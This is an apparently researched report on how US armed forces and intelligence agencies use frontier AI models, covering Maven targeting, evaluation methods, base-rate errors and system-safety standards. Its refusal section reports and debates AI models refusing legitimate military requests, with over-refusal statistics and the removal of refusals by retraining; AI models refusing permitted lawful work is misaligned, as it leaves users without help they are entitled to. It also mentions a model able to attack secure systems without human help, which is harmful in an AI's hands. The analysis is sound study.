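# Frontier AI Models in National Security: Keeping Them Safe, Effective and Aligned with Democratic Values

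## How armed forces and intelligence agencies use frontier models

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for work that ranges from travel forms to lists of targets for air strikes. Commercial companies build these models. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Most of the public record concerns the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In September 2026, a department official said that 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used its AI portal and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

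Several organisations handle a frontier model before a commander reads its output, so the way it reaches its users partly determines whether armed forces and intelligence agencies can use it effectively, safely and in keeping with democratic values.

### General-purpose models and the software before them

Militaries have used software in weapons and intelligence for decades, but each program did one job. The guidance program in a missile steers it toward a heat source or a set of coordinates. An image-recognition program draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels them (truck, launcher, ship) from a list its makers fixed in advance. Project Maven, which the Department of Defense started in 2017 to sort through drone footage, began with software of this kind.

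Developers train a frontier model on enormous amounts of text, code and images, and then train it further to follow instructions. Users type requests in ordinary language, and the same model can translate an intercepted message, summarise forty reports, write a program or draft a plan for moving a brigade.

General-purpose models are attractive because they can do many tasks, but that breadth makes them harder to judge. A tester can show an image-recognition program ten thousand labelled pictures and count the mistakes, but nobody can list in advance everything that 1.7 million people will ask a general-purpose model. Its wrong answers also read as well as its right ones; Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, calls such output "convincing but not always correct". Finally, training gives the model habits, including refusal (declining all or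 part of a user's request), which was never a problem with missile guidance.

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a database search or the ability to run programs, to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A Pentagon task force working with the Army's 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The figure is an estimate from the officer who leads the task force.

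Another official said the department's workforce had made 100,000 agents by spring 2026. Many of these are probably simpler than the agents defined above. In September, an official with access to the same portal complained that they couldn't build agents there at all, and said they got through four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

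### One request, from supplier to commander

The best-documented use of frontier models in military operations is in the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The government owns the system, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, develops it. It brings together material including intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

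Maven outlines potential targets in yellow on the user's screen, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another tool proposes which aircraft and munitions to assign to each target. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) attributes the outlines to image-recognition software trained on millions of labelled pictures, an older, single-purpose kind of AI.

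The fullest account of how frontier models are used alongside Maven is a BBC report of October 2026, available on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC's sources said that analysts used Maven to find and organise imagery, and that the data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs, which they passed up the chain of command.

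Suppose, then, that an analyst wants to know which of the vehicles around a certain depot belong to an air-defence unit.

The supplier, which provides the model to the government directly or through a contractor, trained it months earlier. That original training largely determines what the model knows and which requests it refuses, but a customer can ask for changes. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the US military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

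The supplier also writes a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. OpenAI's principles for defence work, published in July 2026, exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such rules take effect mostly through the contract, and the supplier may see little of what happens on a classified network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that his company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

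The contractor, in this case Palantir, installs the model on the network. It can write the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the analyst's question), choose which databases the model connects to, train it further on military material, and filter its inputs and outputs. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) describes a White House memo under which a vendor that resells another company's model may have to disclose such controls, though the memo does not bind national security systems. Because of these controls, two systems built on the same model can give the analyst different answers, and a test of the model alone covers only part of what the analyst uses.

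These additions also make a system's model harder to replace. The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says* reported in March 2026 that Maven relied on prompts and workflows its builders had made with Claude. When the department decided to replace Claude, the work took about seven months. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play".

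The department decides who gets an account and on which network, and it must authorise a system before anyone uses it. Authorisation can take up to 18 months, and the department is looking for ways to shorten the process, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

The analyst words the question and can compare the model's answer with the images and reports behind it, so he or she has the best chance of noticing if the model has mistaken fuel trucks for missile launchers. The commander, who has the most authority over the outcome but probably knows the least about the model, then reads a one-page summary. He or she can approve a strike, reject it or ask for more information, but cannot tell from the page what the model left out and cannot change how the model works.

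### The main uses, in order of rising stakes

More people use the models for office work than for any other purpose, and an error in this work usually wastes a few hours of someone's time. GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial models, handles sensitive but unclassified information and serves service members, civilian staff and contractors. Its version of ChatGPT helps with documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Army separately built a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that recruiters use to find out which waiver an applicant needs.

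Errors matter more in translation and summary because the reader may never see the original. Officials told Terrill that the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day, and no staff could check more than a small fraction of that. Summary can also produce secrets. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave MeriTalk the hypothetical case of a model that reads maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment data, each properly protected, and infers which units will be unready for combat in the next 60 days, an assessment that no single document contained.

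In intelligence analysis, models infer things that no report states, such as who commands a unit or whether a convoy means an attack. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that studies satellite imagery and ran Maven at the time, announced in 2025 that it planned to send commanders wholly machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. A mistake at this stage can affect every later decision based on the resulting report.

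Cyber operations include defending one's own networks and breaking into other people's. Governments and companies publish mostly about defence. OpenAI, for example, lists cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Agents matter more here than in the uses above because they can act on a network immediately, without a person reading a brief first.

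Planning means working out how to move, supply and use forces. The Straits Times reported that the US military was probably using Claude to help plan operations and analyse intelligence. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, has since described Maven's spread into logistics, simulation and force readiness. He also said that the war with Iran had shown the need for a clearer view of munitions stocks.

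Target nomination means proposing a particular vehicle, building or person for attack. According to defence officials, Maven helped US forces find and strike over 2,000 separate targets during the first four days of the war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that some 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war.

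It is harder to say how much the frontier models contributed to this. According to press accounts, image recognition raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 to about 1,000 a day, and language models raised it further to 5,000. Court filings from June 2026 disclosed that Grok also ran inside Maven during the Iran campaign, so the results can't be attributed to Claude alone. All these figures measure output and don't show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

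The uses described so far are decision support, in which the model informs or recommends and a person decides. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, its software selects and attacks targets without any further human decision. The idea is much older than frontier models. An early version of the Tomahawk missile could have sought out and destroyed Soviet ships without direct human control.

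Palantir treats Maven as decision support, saying that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). OpenAI says that its contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, which still allows decision support. By this definition, a system counts as decision support if a person makes the final decision, however much the software did beforehand, and even if an officer approves a new proposal every three minutes.

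### Adoption since 2024

In November 2024 Anthropic arranged to supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's software and Amazon's cloud. According to the BBC, this made it the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies that do classified work. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. A month later the Department of Defense chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions, under contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, at first with only Gemini.

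The use of frontier models in combat became public in 2026. In January US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and in February the news site Axios reported that they had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over the limits in the company's usage policy. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military kept using Claude during the war.

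Meanwhile, in a letter of 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that gives it stable, long-term funding. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put frontier AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and NVIDIA. Some of these companies train the models, while others mainly provide the computers and networks that run them. By September the military was using ChatGPT and Grok on Maven, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

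Accounts conflict on when the department stopped using Claude. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The BBC's account seems more likely, because it came from several people with knowledge of the systems, while Michael had an interest in presenting the change as finished. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

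A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence work on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The company asked for a rehearing, and the exclusion was still in force in late October. But its sales to civilian agencies were growing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

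Use within the department spread quickly through the autumn. Maven had more than 100,000 users in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), compared with the roughly 20,000 that Tom's Hardware reported in March. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened Maven to every command, including the reserves. ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August.

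The portal's user numbers are uncertain because two officials gave inconsistent figures in the same week. One gave a total of 1.7 million users. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the other's claim of more than 2 million users in a single week. A weekly count of people cannot exceed the number who have ever used the portal, so the officials were either counting different things or using figures from different dates.

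The department also plans to extend frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, and some US allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington.

### Three goals that can come apart

A model is effective if it helps its users do their work better under real conditions and against an opponent who is trying to make them fail. It is safe if the risk of serious harm from errors, tampering or unintended actions stays low enough for the intended use, and if people can stop it when something goes wrong. Its use is consistent with democratic values if it is lawful, respects people's rights and remains answerable to courts, elected representatives and the public.

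A model can be safe, effective or aligned with democratic values without being all three. Suppose a security service uses a model to track dissidents. The model reads their messages, recognises their faces in street-camera footage and predicts where they will meet next. It is effective because it is nearly always right, and an engineer might even call it safe because it does what its operators want and nothing else. But using it this way is undemocratic, and would be more so if the model were more accurate.

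## What makes a model effective for military and intelligence work

Judging whether a model is effective requires comparing how well people do their mission with and without it, under the conditions in which they actually work. For example, an effective model helps an analyst who is looking for an air-defence unit's vehicles around a depot to find more of the missile launchers, and mistake fewer fuel trucks for launchers, before the launchers drive away.

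Officials and suppliers more often quote measures that are easier to count. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, gives a score that can be compared across models, but the questions may have little to do with the analyst's work. User numbers show that people find a tool convenient. GenAI.mil's near-daily users may well like its summaries, but those who haven't read the originals can't tell what the model got wrong.

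Speed can mislead in the same way. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, staff officers and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons they were given. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked. Air University, which trains the Air Force's officers, reports that the software was about as accurate as people overall, but that in one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid. A correction found later would have raised that figure above 90%. The eight seconds also exclude the time needed to check the plans. If each check took five minutes, a planner would need 50 minutes for the tools' ten plans and 15 minutes for the staff's three.

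### Measuring effectiveness

"Good at intelligence analysis" is too broad to test, so evaluators need a specific task, such as whether an analyst using the model can pick out the vehicles of an air-defence unit from 40 images and a dozen reports in half an hour. Defining the task includes deciding which mistakes matter most, since a missed launcher could shoot down an aircraft and a truck mistaken for one could get its driver killed.

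The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a toolkit in December 2024 for people who run generative AI projects. It includes a guide to deciding whether generative AI suits the job, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). Even a well-chosen project will probably need several attempts to define effectiveness. Testers' "starting metrics will not be the correct metrics", according to the slides in the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024).

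Testers then need ground truth, the correct answers against which they mark the model. For the depot, they can park the vehicles themselves, so they know the right answer. A summary of 40 reports is harder to mark because it can be good or bad in many ways, so experts have to judge each one. In 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI to build test sets for military jobs of this kind, such as organising the findings of after-action reports (DefenseScoop, 2024). Questions about intentions, such as whether a convoy means an attack, are harder still because the truth may emerge months later or never. Testers can use old cases with known outcomes, but the model's training data may have included them.

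The next step is to compare analysts who have the model with equally good analysts who don't. Published results rarely include this comparison. In DASH-3, a later Air Force experiment, the best AI tool produced viable plans 97% of the time and took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The gap is large, but it compares the best machine with typical people, and the tools were not necessarily frontier models. It is also weak evidence of how planners perform with the software. The officer in charge said his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts), but Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. A tired planner might approve a subtly bad plan that they would never have written. For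 this reason, the CDAO tells testers in its slides to evaluate the person and the model as a unit.

Analysts also need to know when to trust the model, which depends on calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 judgments it rates 80% likely are correct. Two models might each get 80 of 100 judgments right. One assigns 90% confidence to every judgment. The other assigns 98% confidence to 50 judgments and gets 49 of them right, then assigns 62% to the rest and gets 31 right. An analyst using the second model knows which 50 judgments to check, but that advantage is lost if the one-page brief for the commander leaves out the percentages.

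Operational testing brings these elements together by having realistic users work with the system under realistic conditions and against a realistic opponent. The CDAO describes it as assessing a system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability where the department will use it. Roughly, suitability means that ordinary units can operate and maintain the system, and survivability means that it keeps working under attack. The Department of Defense (2024) set out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems in a manual that took effect on 9 December of that year. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stage, when engineers look for faults while they can still change the design.

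An operational test of the depot task could give the model to half the intelligence teams at an exercise. The opposing force puts out decoys, moves its launchers at night, plants false reports and cuts the network for an hour. Because the testers know where every launcher was, they can count how many each team found, how many it reported that weren't there and how long it took. They can also check whether the commander's decisions improved. The two groups of teams then swap, in case one was better than the other to begin with.

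Some of the department's testers have asked real users to judge models, though in simpler settings. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for military medicine. Such comparisons help a buyer choose between models, but they cannot show whether patients would do better without any of them.

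No test covers all the conditions a model will meet. When engineers test an aircraft at two speeds, they can use physics to work out how it will behave at the speeds in between. The Department of Defense notes that machine-learning systems lack a comparable theory, and concludes that testing must continue after a system enters service. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), the final report of a group that studied generative AI for the department, lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems that restrict where the department can use generative AI. The report, published a year before GenAI.mil opened, recommends placing test teams inside pilot projects.

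### What military benchmarks show

Exercises with real units are expensive, so researchers have built benchmarks that cover parts of military work. These benchmarks can at least rule out weak models.

The simplest kind of evaluation tests knowledge. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to generate questions from US military doctrine (the armed forces' written principles and procedures) and ten years of defence news. The team kept 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones. GPT-5 scored 92.2% on the multiple-choice questions. The team's far smaller specialised model scored 86.0%, compared with 72.0% for the general model they built it from. On the open questions, which another AI model marked, GPT-5 averaged 72.3 out of 100 and the specialised model 64.5.

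GPT-5, a general-purpose frontier model, scored higher on defence questions than a small model with special training. Its lead may be slightly inflated because the researchers used GPT-5 to choose which questions to keep. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence firm, paid for most of the work and employs three of the researchers. All the source documents were public, while intelligence analysts work largely with non-public material.

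*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know the rules of war, using 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The 21 models tested had average scores from 81% to 95%, with lower scores on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. One question describes a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians and has a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive relative to that advantage and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A commander applying this rule would still have to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive.

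*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that decision. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had nine models recommend what to do. The tactical score covers choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of friendly forces. A separate compliance score is the number of legally compliant decisions divided by the number of times a legal constraint applied. To imitate the confusion of combat, the researchers also hid between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, or added contradictory reports.

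The leading commercial models mostly kept within the law, while small models that could run on field equipment had violation rates close to 70%. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to fit weaker hardware. Violations became less common when models wrote out their reasoning first. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to remember from training, but their more rigorous check works only on models whose inner workings can be inspected, so the commercial models may have recognised some of the battles.

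The two studies tested different models, but together they suggest that knowing a rule is much easier than applying it. Small models scored between 81% and 91% on the questions Johns and colleagues wrote, but small models broke the law most of the time in the scenarios of Li and colleagues. An average can hide this kind of weakness, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which studies defence procurement, criticises aggregate scores in general for the same reason. The situations in these benchmarks also do not react to the model's choices, as they would in a simulated crisis. Johns and colleagues say that a high score on their test is no evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

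### How 99% accuracy can produce mostly false alarms

Even a model with an excellent score on a fair test can be wrong about most of the cases it flags in use if real cases are rare. The proportion of real cases in the group the model searches is called the base rate.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to search the records of 100,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets, such as members of an armed group. The model correctly classifies 99% of the targets and 99% of everyone else.

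| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The model flags 1,098 people and is right about 99 of them, or 9%. The other 999 have done nothing to deserve attention. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.09

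The numerator is the chance that a person is a target and the model flags them. The denominator is that same chance plus the chance that a person isn't a target and the model flags them. Even a 1% error rate produces about 999 false flags when it applies to 99,900 people who aren't targets.

Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading measure. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of these people, which beats the model, but it would be useless. Test results can also mislead if the test includes too many targets. If testers use 1,000 targets and 1,000 other people, the model flags 990 targets and 10 others, so 99% of its flags are correct. When the agency runs the same model on the population, only 9% of its flags are correct, because targets are much rarer there.

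A flag from this model gives an analyst a good lead but very weak proof that someone is a target. It raises the chance from one in a thousand to about one in eleven. The model also cuts the number of files to read from 100,000 to 1,098. At half an hour each, one analyst would still need nearly 14 weeks to read them, and there will be pressure to skip the reading. A frontier model makes skipping it easier, because it can attach a fluent and plausible explanation to each of the 999 false flags.

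The agency can increase the share of correct flags by narrowing the search first. If other evidence reduces the group to 1,000 people and all 100 targets are still in it, the model flags 99 targets and nine others, so 92% of its flags are correct. A second check also helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the model's, as they might be if an analyst looks at a different source. Rerunning the same model on the same records probably won't help much, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

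In practice, nobody knows the base rate. If the population contained ten targets instead of 100, only 1% of the flags would be correct, but the analyst would see almost the same number of flags. Members of an armed group also try to look like everyone else, so the 99% hit rate may not hold for them. An agency can estimate the share of correct flags by investigating a random sample, and should do so before anyone acts on the rest.

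### How often models refuse

A model is less effective when it refuses legitimate requests. Soldiers ask about violence because it is part of their job. Someone who asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs may want to help a patrol spot them, but the question resembles ones that suppliers train their models to refuse.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest published measurements of refusals. Its authors all work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that they considered realistic and common, and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers put these to 31 public models and three of their own. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another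 AI model then sorted the matching replies into refusals, deflections (vague answers or changes of subject) and admissions that the model lacked the information.

| Model | Answered (%) | Deflected (%) | Blank (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
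| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 96.7 |

The highest refusal rate was 98.2%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. EdgeRunner's own model, EdgeRunner 20B, is an OpenAI model given further training on military material. It refused 96.7% of the questions, almost exactly as many as the original, so teaching a model about military work evidently doesn't make it willing to discuss it.

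The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so GPT 5.2's 95% refusal rate does not apply to everything soldiers ask in a day. The researchers also tested the versions that suppliers offer to the public, and government versions may refuse less. However, the method probably makes the models look more useful than they are. It counts a vague reply as an answer if the reply contains none of the phrases that signal a refusal, and nobody checked whether the answers were right.

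Johns and colleagues found far fewer refusals. No model declined more than 1.7% of their 519 questions about rules, but they had screened out violent content. GPT-5 Mini, which appears in both studies, refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the questions about rules. DeepSeek R1, also in both, refused the fewest of the veterans' questions among the public models but had the second-highest refusal rate on the rules. A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the questions, so a buyer can't rely on a rate, or even a ranking, from someone else's questions.

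FitzGerald and colleagues also measured how making a model refuse less affects its performance. They produced several modified versions of EdgeRunner 20B. One answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%, and its scores fell by about 2% on both military and general tests. Another answered 93.1%, but its military scores fell by 14.3% on average and its general scores by 5.6%. That version did 24% worse on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft, a subject that rarely triggers refusals. A version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that refused very little scored 12.3% lower on general tests.

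Specialisation does not always reduce general performance this much. Park and colleagues added military knowledge without trying to stop refusals, and their model averaged 64.7 on general tests, slightly above the 63.5 of the standard model of the same size and family. Based on these two studies, most of the loss seems to come from stopping a finished model from refusing. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military model should be designed for military use from the start. Their employer would benefit commercially from this approach, but the losses in its own product are evidence for it.

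### Whether a model that may refuse is unfit for military use

FitzGerald and colleagues hold that a model "must not refuse to answer" a legitimate military request. The Department of Defense warned that lives could be lost if a model stopped cooperating during an operation, and a federal appeals court accepted Claude's past refusals as part of the evidence for excluding it, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The worry is reasonable. Johns and colleagues found few refusals but point out that even rare ones matter because they tend to concentrate in high-stakes questions, such as when troops may open fire.

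But some refusals are correct. The law obliges soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a model that declines to plan an attack on a working hospital has not failed its user in any way that should matter to an armed force. Under a rule against all refusals, this would be a defect. Johns and colleagues propose instead that developers train models to tell lawful requests from prohibited ones.

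Current models are not good at this. In the same study, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to make models refuse questions about lawful conduct, and one model declined questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because the questions mentioned borders. A model that makes such mistakes is a poor judge of what a unit may lawfully do. In many cases it would do better to answer and state its objection, leaving the decision to the commander and the legal adviser.

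A model that always complies can also be unreliable, and its failures are harder to see. Suppose one model refuses 50 of 1,000 requests and gets 48 of the others wrong, while another refuses nothing and gets 100 wrong. They fail about equally often, but the first model's user knows at once about half of the failures and can look elsewhere for an answer, while all 100 of the second model's wrong answers look like right ones. The EdgeRunner version that answered 93% of the veterans' questions lost 14% on military tasks, which shows that fewer refusals can come with more errors.

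An armed force can also measure how often a model refuses requests before depending on it. It can write several hundred requests based on its own work, test them on the exact version on its network, and repeat the test whenever the supplier or contractor changes something. Refusal rates depend on the settings as well as the model. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the veterans' questions when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first.

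Such a test can't show that a model will never refuse. If a model answers all of 300 representative requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would answer all 300 about one time in twenty. The test also can't identify which request will fail. Armed forces already carry spares to deal with this kind of uncertainty in radios and engines.

So the claim is too broad. It is strongest when a refusal would leave people in danger with no time to do anything else, such as when a crew has seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The analyst at the depot has half an hour, so if the model refuses, he or she can rephrase the question, try a different model or go back to the images. For that job, a small, known refusal rate matters less than how often the model mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher.

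## What makes a model safe to deploy

The same mistake can make a model both ineffective and unsafe. An analyst who mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher wastes time, but if a commander then bombs the truck, the driver may die.

People use "safe" in two senses when describing models. In defence engineering, a practice called system safety treats a system as safe when engineers have listed the ways it could cause harm, rated how bad and how likely each one is, and reduced the worst of them, and a named official has accepted the remaining risk. AI companies usually apply the word to the model itself, which they test for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment, meaning that it pursues aims or takes actions its developers and users did not intend. For example, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6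 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity because the model, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in secure systems and attack them without human help.

A model could do well on all of a company's tests and still fail to mention a family in a report on a target. Another might summarise such reports almost perfectly but still be dangerous to connect to a network.

### The hazards of one use

The US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, covers both hardware and software (Air Force, *Standard Practice System Safety*, current edition 2023). Its basic rule is that engineers should eliminate hazards where they can and otherwise reduce the risk. Laurence Mutuel, of the safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, divides this work into eight steps in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (2024).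 The steps are easiest to follow for a single use, such as a model that summarises reports of civilians near a depot.

First, the team records the method and scope of its analysis, which should cover the whole system, not just the model.

Next, the team looks for hazards. Mutuel favours system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which engineers start from the losses people want to avoid and work out how each action could lead to one. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong in the circumstances, mistimed, stopped too soon or continued too long. For example, the model might omit a family living in the depot's gatehouse. It might report civilians who left a month ago, so that the commander spares a launcher that later shoots down an aircraft. It might mention the family ten minutes after the strike, or stop updating the summary while people are still arriving.

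In the third step, the team rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. The standard has four grades of severity, and anything that can kill belongs in the top one, "catastrophic". For likelihood, suppose the department expects to use the model for 5,000 strikes, and that in tests the model omits a report of civilians from 0.4% of summaries. At that rate, 20 summaries would omit such a report, and if analysts catch 15 of them, five would reach a commander. Some of those five strikes may harm nobody, since the commander might have other information or the civilians might be away, but a death is likely at some point in the system's life. Because the hazard is both catastrophic and likely, it counts as "high" risk, the worst of four levels.

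The fourth step is to find ways to reduce that risk, which the standard ranks in order of preference. The first is to remove the hazard. The system could pass every report of civilians to the commander in full instead of summarising it. If that leaves too much to read, engineers can build in a check, such as separate software that searches the reports for mentions of people and blocks the brief until it includes every mention. Warnings on the screen rank lower. Instructions and training come last because they depend on a tired analyst remembering them.

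The team then builds the check and tests whether it works. Omissions might drop from 20 to two. In the seventh step, an official accepts the remaining risk in writing. The department reserves higher risks for more senior officials, so someone with real authority has to sign for those two briefs. In the eighth step, which lasts as long as the system does, the team records errors and reopens the analysis when the model, the reports or the use changes.

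The standard's method for deciding how thoroughly to check software fits this model badly. Engineers base that decision partly on how much control the software has over the hazard, so software that only informs a person gets less scrutiny than software that acts by itself. The summariser controls nothing, but the commander may know only what its summary includes.

The standard has other gaps. The department added civilian harm to it in 2023, but a briefing published that year by the defence-industry association NDIA noted that it contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. A working group has since identified 62 gaps of all kinds. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the group was considering whether to revise the standard or replace it with one from outside the government.

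### Whether AI companies have weakened the meaning of "safe"

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies' definition of safety is displacing the stricter one that defence engineers use. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

"Frontier AI Models in National Security" begins its argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power. Starr wanted a limit on risk that did not depend on what a particular reactor could achieve. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life, and a design target far below it. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept.

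Governments have not agreed on any such thresholds for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, companies have used their own definitions instead, which concern what a model is meant to do or what someone might do with it. An official cannot use either kind to estimate how often a particular system will hurt people in a particular use. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and have no general test for "vehicles". By the same logic, a model's score on general tasks does not justify letting it help choose targets.

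The two researchers also accuse the companies of borrowing engineering terms and changing their meaning. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a target for how robust a model's safeguards should be. Traditionally, a safety case is an argument that a system meets a target someone else has already set. If the company building the system also sets the target, it can choose one the system will meet. An official who hears the familiar term may approve a system that only appears to comply.

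Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about what company tests leave out. Their claim that these tests have displaced military safety standards is weaker, because MIL-STD-882E is still in force and no company can repeal it. Their best example is Task Force Lima, the Defense Department's group on generative AI, which they say evaluated models by their capabilities rather than starting from established safety practice.

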